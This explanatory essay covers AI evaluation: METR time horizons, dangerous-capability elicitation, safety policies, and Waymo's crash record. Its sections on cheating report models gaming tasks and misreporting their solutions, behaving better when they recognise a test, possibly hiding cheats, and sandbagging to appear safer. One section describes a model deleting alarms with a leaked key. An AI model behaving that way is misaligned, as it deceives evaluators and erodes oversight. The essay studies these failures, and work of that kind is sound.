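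Nguyen and Fithian applied a version of this method to METR's 228 tasks in October 2026 and compared each task's estimated difficulty with the time it takes a person. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI models, but tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes were almost equally hard. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

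To check that their curve was an improvement and not just more flexible, they fitted it to some of the task families and predicted the results on the others. It did better than METR's type of curve on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the reanalysis provides little evidence about whether 11.3 hours was right for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the models' estimated abilities and plotted them directly, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart, and closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. This suggests that the chart is a good guide to which models are more able and how fast they are improving, even where the number of hours is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

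They also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. It might level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. Item response theory also can't correct for cheating, because it uses the same record of passes and fails. If a tester counts cheated runs as successes, the model's estimated ability goes up along with its time horizon.

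The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI models better in some fields than in others. METR found only a weak link between human time and difficulty in video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with how often its models succeeded. In such fields, a time horizon would be close to meaningless even if no model had cheated and every timing were exact.

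### What the November figures suggest about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR extended its chart in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months.

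The update also has a combined index, the MCI. Epoch AI publishes a similar estimate, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to put results from many benchmarks on one scale. Because the scale does not refer to human time, Epoch can include tests that nobody has timed people on, and a flaw in one test has less effect on the total. But the scores are only informative as comparisons between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

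GPT-6 Astra is a later model with a higher score on Epoch's index, so if its time horizon is about 40 hours, the estimates of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are probably too high. Two of the counting rules had intervals, which overlap between 13 and 40 hours, and a figure in that range would fit all of this evidence. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by November and Epoch's index covers more than software. Still, it supports METR's judgment in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

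A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Both indices depend on which tests exist, and most tests consist of tasks that a program can check. METR's update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch also gave six models real work from its office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, even though two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

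The tasks that a program can check are the easiest to use in a test, but developers can also train models on them with outcome rewards, so models are likely to do unusually well on them. A one-week time horizon is good evidence about well-defined programming work but much weaker evidence about a week's work in most jobs.

### Do newer models cheat less?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). By December, results were more mixed. The safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, repeating each version five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's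 Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

If the best models have really stopped cheating, their time horizons will be much easier to measure. When the share of cheated runs, c, is close to zero, METR's three rules give almost the same estimate, and the value of q no longer matters.

But a model may also cheat less in tests because it recognizes them as tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an obvious shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice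 calls it very tentative.

The same experiments showed how easily a tester can miss a cheat. Across a larger set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for the next best model. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because the model's descriptions of its solutions were innocent. A closer look at the code showed that the solutions used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference was large enough to matter.

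METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since a developer that could detect this would probably detect worse behavior too. It also credited OpenAI with not penalizing what the model wrote in its reasoning. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The three counting rules would also agree in that case, since all of them would count every hidden cheat as an honest success.

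## Dangerous-capability tests: acting on what a model might be able to do

METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheated runs as failures, which suits anyone who wants honest work from a model. For people who worry that a model could help an attacker, the same behavior can show what the model is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a coding model had to attack a simulated network without setting off too many alarms. The model set off too many, but then found a key that the test's designers had accidentally exposed in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. This would count as cheating in a test of an office assistant, but OpenAI took it as a sign of skill because real intruders do much the same. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed the test.

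### Why these tests look for an upper bound

Companies and governments use dangerous-capability tests to decide how to protect or restrict a model before anyone has misused it. They worry mainly about cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. A track record would come too late to guide these decisions. A driverless car can build up miles under supervision, but the equivalent record for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon would be a record of attacks. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because a release with a 10% chance of leading to a disaster within a year would still get through the year without one nine times out of ten.

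The tester therefore wants an upper bound, a level of ability the model is unlikely to exceed, whoever uses it. An ordinary benchmark score is closer to a lower bound, since it records what the model did with one tester's help. That is often what a buyer of useful work needs to know.

| | Buying useful work | Guarding against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will it succeed at my tasks? | Could anyone get it to succeed? |
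| Repeated attempts | Nearly all should succeed | One success may be enough |
| A refusal | Counts as a failure | May hide an ability |
| The worse error | Estimating too high | Estimating too low |

When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in biology, it follows the right-hand column and counts refusals as successes. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time on one set of questions about laboratory work. A model that answers half the questions correctly and refuses another 30% would score 50% as an assistant but 80% when assessed for dangerous capability.

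### How testers bring out an ability

**Elicitation** means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The **elicitation gap** is the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance when better elicited.

Testers usually start by changing the prompt, which takes almost no effort. They add worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. Next they give it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run it inside a "scaffold", a program that feeds the results of its actions back to it. They can also run many attempts and keep the best. Training the model further on similar tasks takes the most work.

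Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the gains from such methods on a single scale. They took a model whose training had used an amount of computing C and looked at how well it performed with the improvement. Then they estimated C′, the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without it:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

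Toolformer, for example, was a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much computing, so on these tests the tools improved Toolformer's results by more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with before |
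|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompt to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | the same |
| Scaffold with memory and subtasks | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
| Best of 100 attempts, chosen by a trained verifier | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

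Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, and most of their figures are minimums from a few benchmarks. They did not know how large the gains would be if the methods were combined, but the general size of the gains is clear enough. Further training usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4, so those percentages would come to less than $500,000 and less than $5,000. Far more people can afford that than can train a leading model, and some of them will use methods invented after the developer ran its tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which protections begin at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one.

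The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make elicitation more systematic. The checklist in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing gross failures, and reporting the methods that didn't help as well as those that did. AISI also considers which attackers could use each method. A lone amateur may be able to write a clever prompt but lack the skill or money to run a team of cooperating agents. AISI compares the gains from elicitation to those from a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. This estimate is close to the range in the 2023 survey and may rest on the same evidence.

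More recent results show how much models gain from working longer. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Each model could process up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best model completed 22 steps on average and was still making progress when it reached the limit. An attacker who used more tokens would presumably get further, so 22 steps is not an upper bound.

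Expert help can also make up for what a model can't do alone. One of OpenAI's simulated attacks required the model to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its flaw and exploit it. OpenAI reports that earlier models succeeded only when it gave them the memory addresses they needed. Testing those models without help would have recorded a failure, even though they could have been useful to a skilled attacker who could supply the addresses.

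### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

Testers rarely know how large the elicitation gap is, because they don't know a model's true ability. To get around this problem in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used two methods to hide abilities they knew their models had. They then measured how much of the hidden ability each elicitation technique recovered.

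On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the full ability, whichever of two methods the researchers had used to hide it, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only further training recovered the ability when it had been hidden with the method that was harder to undo. Combinations of techniques tended to work better than single ones, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend further training wherever the tester can do it.

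An artificially hidden ability may behave differently from one that a model fails to use. But the programming result shows that thorough prompting can completely fail to bring out an ability the model has. Outside testers who can only prompt a model should therefore be more cautious about reporting that it can't do something.

### When failed elicitation sets a limit

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of an ability, it is almost impossible to prove that a model lacks one, because there is always another prompt to try. A safety decision requires less than proof, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer would have to show before treating a model's failure on a test as a limit on what it can do.

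One part of the argument is that human attackers are unlikely to succeed where testers failed if the testers are better at getting results from the model. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists, would probably be more skilled, and could read the same published research. The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve. If it has published the model's weights (the internal numbers learned in training), it can't withdraw them, and no team can stand in for everyone who may ever work on the model.

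The other part concerns the model, which might do better in use than it did in the test. A developer can train it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. A low score after training is then a limit if three claims hold:

1. Whatever holds the model back on the test tasks also holds it back on the training tasks.
2. The training gives a lower reward when the model does worse than it could.
3. Training removes the behavior that it gives a lower reward.

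Each claim can fail for ordinary reasons. The first fails if a weakness affects only tasks left out of training. For example, a developer might have only ten kinds of dangerous task and train on five, while the weakness affects just one of the other five. The second fails if people have to demonstrate or grade the work and don't know the best way for a model to do it. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model that learned to imitate the experts might have done worse. The third fails when there are too few examples to learn from, or when the model never succeeds during training. A capable model might also underperform on purpose to appear safer, and developers would then need evidence that their training had stopped it from doing so.

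Training can also make the estimate too high. If the training tasks are nearly identical to the test, the model may learn a skill it didn't have before. That is acceptable in an upper bound if attackers could do the same training, but otherwise it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Even a perfectly elicited model can fail by chance. If a model fails a task 16 times in a row, its success rate could still plausibly be as high as 17%. If its true rate were 1%, it would fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, but an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This matters more for guessing at a flaw in software, which is easy to repeat, than for a laboratory procedure, where each failure uses up weeks and materials.

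### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. The company was concerned that the model might help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stricter safeguards for any model that had reached the danger threshold or that the company had not shown to be far enough below it.

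Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection. But it could not show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for the safeguards themselves, and its rule was to apply them when this was uncertain.

The decision was easier because the safeguards were narrow and ready. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on them because it expected a coming model to need them. Separate programs called classifiers checked what users sent and what the model wrote, and blocked a small class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, since a thief would have to move a very large file. The classifiers added a moderate amount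 of computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but most users could carry on as before. Anthropic said it might relax the safeguards if later tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing the warning tests

OpenAI made a similar decision about cyberattacks in February 2026. It rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model met that standard.

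OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that all needed three skills: finding advanced ways into a system, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It has a test for each skill, with a "canary" threshold that works as an early warning. Missing any threshold is evidence that a model lacks something a severe attack would need. A model that passes all three may still fail in the real world, because the tests are easier. For instance, the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

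GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles. It broke into vulnerable web applications in 90% of runs, compared with 87% for its predecessor. The clearest change was in simulated network attacks, where it completed 12 of 15 and its predecessor completed 8. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which suits a search for an upper bound. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass such a test about 81% of the time.

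The two models differed less than their labels suggest. OpenAI had decided GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High, and it uses the web application test to measure consistency. A difference of three percentage points on that test is about three runs out of 102, which could easily be luck.

The outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and made it continue when it gave up or asked for hints. The model succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though Irregular ran it with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes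 the High label as conservative and finds the model strongest on bounded, well-defined tasks.

OpenAI could therefore show that the model completed most of its simulated attacks on undefended networks, but not whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. OpenAI released the model with extra safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions, monitored its use, made people who often used its most dangerous functions verify their identity, and sent some risky requests to a weaker model.

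### Claude Mythos Preview: restricting a model that had already found flaws

Anthropic had more direct evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

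Finding these flaws was a realized result, but Anthropic had to estimate how much harm attackers could do with the same ability. AISI's tests helped with part of that estimate. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

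AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. By June, the version Anthropic had given to its partners had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some early comparisons had used a weaker internal version of the model.

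Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, which mostly reflects skill at exploiting flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview also scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing. Skeptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating, arguing that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI found that the apparent tie came partly from the weaker version of Mythos and partly from tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

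The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and organizations that searched three or four times as hard with an older model might have seen a similar rise. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in judging which ones were real and serious.

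This weakens Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills, but it does little to weaken the case for restricting the model. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If many people could already find flaws with AI, exploiting them was the harder part, and the evidence of a jump is strongest for exploitation.

### What companies and the EU require

A company that treats the results of a single round of tests as an upper bound on what a model can do will sometimes be wrong. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, allows for this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* also lists areas where OpenAI is still developing its elicitation methods because it doesn't yet formally track the risk.

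Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A new version replaced this approach in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But the company says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it plans to publish risk reports, some with outside review.

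The European Union's rules are more specific about elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter applies to the models that pose the most serious risks. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must try at least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model could, and give the model the tools and scaffolds that it will have in its expected use. The code also covers the conditions under which testers work:

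- Testers get access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- They get enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.
- They get enough computing, staff and engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that would make the model look less able than it is.

Companies also need independent outside testers, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. To use the second exemption, a company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, with a margin for error. Those benchmarks may miss an ability that fuller elicitation would bring out. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the models have no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

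CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation requirement with what eight developers do. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per task in some weapons-related tests.

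### How much caution is enough?

Critics can object that no set of tests covers every prompt, tool and training method, so a company could say it "cannot rule out" dangerous capabilities in almost any model and restrict that model indefinitely. The phrase can also serve as advertising, because it suggests that a product is powerful without requiring the company to prove it.

Caution can also delay a developer's work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, the level above High, in its unreleased model Astra. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era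 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that by then the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. A separate security incident had also contributed to these measures.

The usual reply is that the two possible errors have unequal costs. Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary waste money and annoy users, while a missing safeguard could contribute to a disaster. This reply does set a limit if somebody puts numbers on it. Let p be the chance that an unprotected release leads to a disaster, H the harm, r the share of that harm a precaution would prevent, and C its cost. The precaution is worth taking when

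p > C / (r × H)

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has probability p if no precautions are taken. Safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent half the expected harm, while withholding the model costs $5 billion and would prevent 90% of it. The safeguards are worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1%. Withholding the model costs another $4.95 billion and prevents another 40% of the expected harm, so it beats the safeguards only when p exceeds about 12%.

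| Chance of disaster without protection | Best choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Ordinary release |
| 0.1% to 12% | Release with safeguards |
| Above 12% | Withhold the model |

On this reasoning, being unable to rule out a dangerous capability can justify a safeguard that imposes little burden, but a more burdensome one requires more evidence. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.3-Codex fit that pattern, because both companies released the model and applied safeguards to a narrow set of uses. Restricting Mythos Preview imposed a greater burden, and Anthropic had stronger evidence for it.

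Nobody can measure p well, and with a large enough figure for H, the calculation will justify almost any precaution. Restrictions can also cause harm. If defenders can't use a model to find flaws, those flaws stay open longer, which is a reason to give defenders access first instead of withholding it from everyone.

The reply also depends on tests that can lower p, and some do. OpenAI's tests ruled out High ability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7. Critics have a stronger complaint when a company doesn't say beforehand which result would clear a model. OpenAI's canary tests partly answer this complaint, because missing a threshold is a reason not to treat a model as High. Anthropic's current policy leaves the choice of tests open, which lets the company adapt to new risks but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a restriction should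 begin or end.

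## Driverless cars: permission earned by miles driven

Regulators of driverless cars, unlike testers of dangerous capabilities, can wait for some results before they decide. A company can test its cars with a person behind the wheel who can take over, count the miles and crashes, and then ask to remove the person. But serious crashes are so rare per mile that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its track record proves much about its safety.

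Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has exactly this death rate, λ. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is very nearly e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, n has to be large enough that this chance is only 5%:

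n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Since the rate is in the denominator, more common events give an answer sooner:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

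The quicker answers don't show how well a car avoids fatal crashes, though. It could be very good at avoiding bumps in traffic and still mishandle the rare situations that kill people.

The 275-million-mile requirement is also a minimum, because a single death raises it to about 435 million miles and a second raises it to about 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer.

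*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates of billions of miles, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy matters little at 11 billion miles, when the fleet would have had about 99 deaths. The assumption that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers matters much more. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have about a 75% chance of driving 435 million miles with no more than one death, which would be enough to show that it is safer than they are.

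RAND's calculation also assumes no prior knowledge of the car. One researcher, writing in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. Suppose simulations and supervised driving have made engineers 90% confident that a fleet causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, with a 10% chance that it causes twice as many. After 100 million miles without a death, their confidence in the lower death rate should rise to almost 99%, or to 89% if they had started at 50%.

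### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas for which it publishes crash comparisons: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

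| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
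| Injury crash with a motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for any error in the human benchmark.

The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, including those in which another driver ran into the Waymo, against a benchmark of 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference between 9 and 13 could easily be chance.

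### Is the comparison fair?

The benchmark varies widely by location. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day because it lacks figures for how much people drive at each hour.

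Another problem is that companies have to report even minor contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report a crash to anyone. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the adjustment doesn't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

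Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes did. Airbags deploy even in an empty car, so the drop in injury crashes probably isn't just because Waymo's cars sometimes have no one in them to injure.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Insurance data help separate out the effect of old cars. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

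Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. That is much better than an unsupported company claim, but Waymo or its partners still did most of the analysis. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not carry over to other roads, and they don't measure how the cars drive in snow, because these cities get no appreciable amount of it.

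### Can anyone say yet whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths?

Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. Even if nobody had died, the upper limit on the rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. If one of its three most serious crashes was fatal, the limit would be about 1.75, and if all three were, it would be about 2.9.

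The human figure of 1.09 also isn't the right comparison, because it covers the whole country, including freeways and country roads, and all vehicles, including motorcycles and heavy trucks. Waymo has prepared a local benchmark for fatal crashes but considers its own mileage too small to use it yet.

That could change in spring 2027, when the fleet would pass 435 million miles if it kept up its pace from the second quarter of 2026, about 50 million miles a quarter. In the meantime there is indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is an estimate of competence from Waymo's own simulator, and it covers only kinds of crash that human drivers have already had.

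### A software update and the school buses

Waymo's record combines results from many versions of its software. Waymo defends this by arguing that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few to assess each one. Researchers often group different makers' automatic braking systems in the same way.

The results have been stable so far. An earlier analysis by Waymo, at 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, almost the same as the current figures. Those earlier miles make up only about a fifth of the later total. The company's way of developing and checking software has therefore produced good results over several years, which is a reason to expect the next version to be good as well, though miles driven by that version would be stronger evidence.

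One example of what can go wrong is a fault in how Waymo's cars handled stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The report traces the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive on to clear the road because its software had determined that it was in the bus's way.

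Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July, but those miles were no evidence about a fault that first appeared in August. The new software version reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo recorded the first known incident on September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix between November 5 and 17. In December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

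This fault barely showed in the per-mile average. The cars drove about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles, and none of them counted as a crash. A more useful rate would divide the illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. NHTSA (2025) did make one sensible use of the mileage in the investigation it opened in October, reasoning that if someone had noticed one such incident in a fleet that drove so far, there had probably been others.

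Incidents continued after the fix. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed it illegally. The car's pass counts as a failure in a track record, and it should, because the remote assistants are part of the service. An engineer trying to prevent another such failure needs to know that the software stopped and asked, and that the assistant gave the wrong answer.

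In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, in a case covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, so the problem had persisted. The fix may still have helped, because almost a year had passed since it was made in November 2025, compared with about three months between the faulty release and the fix, and the fleet was driving more miles each week.

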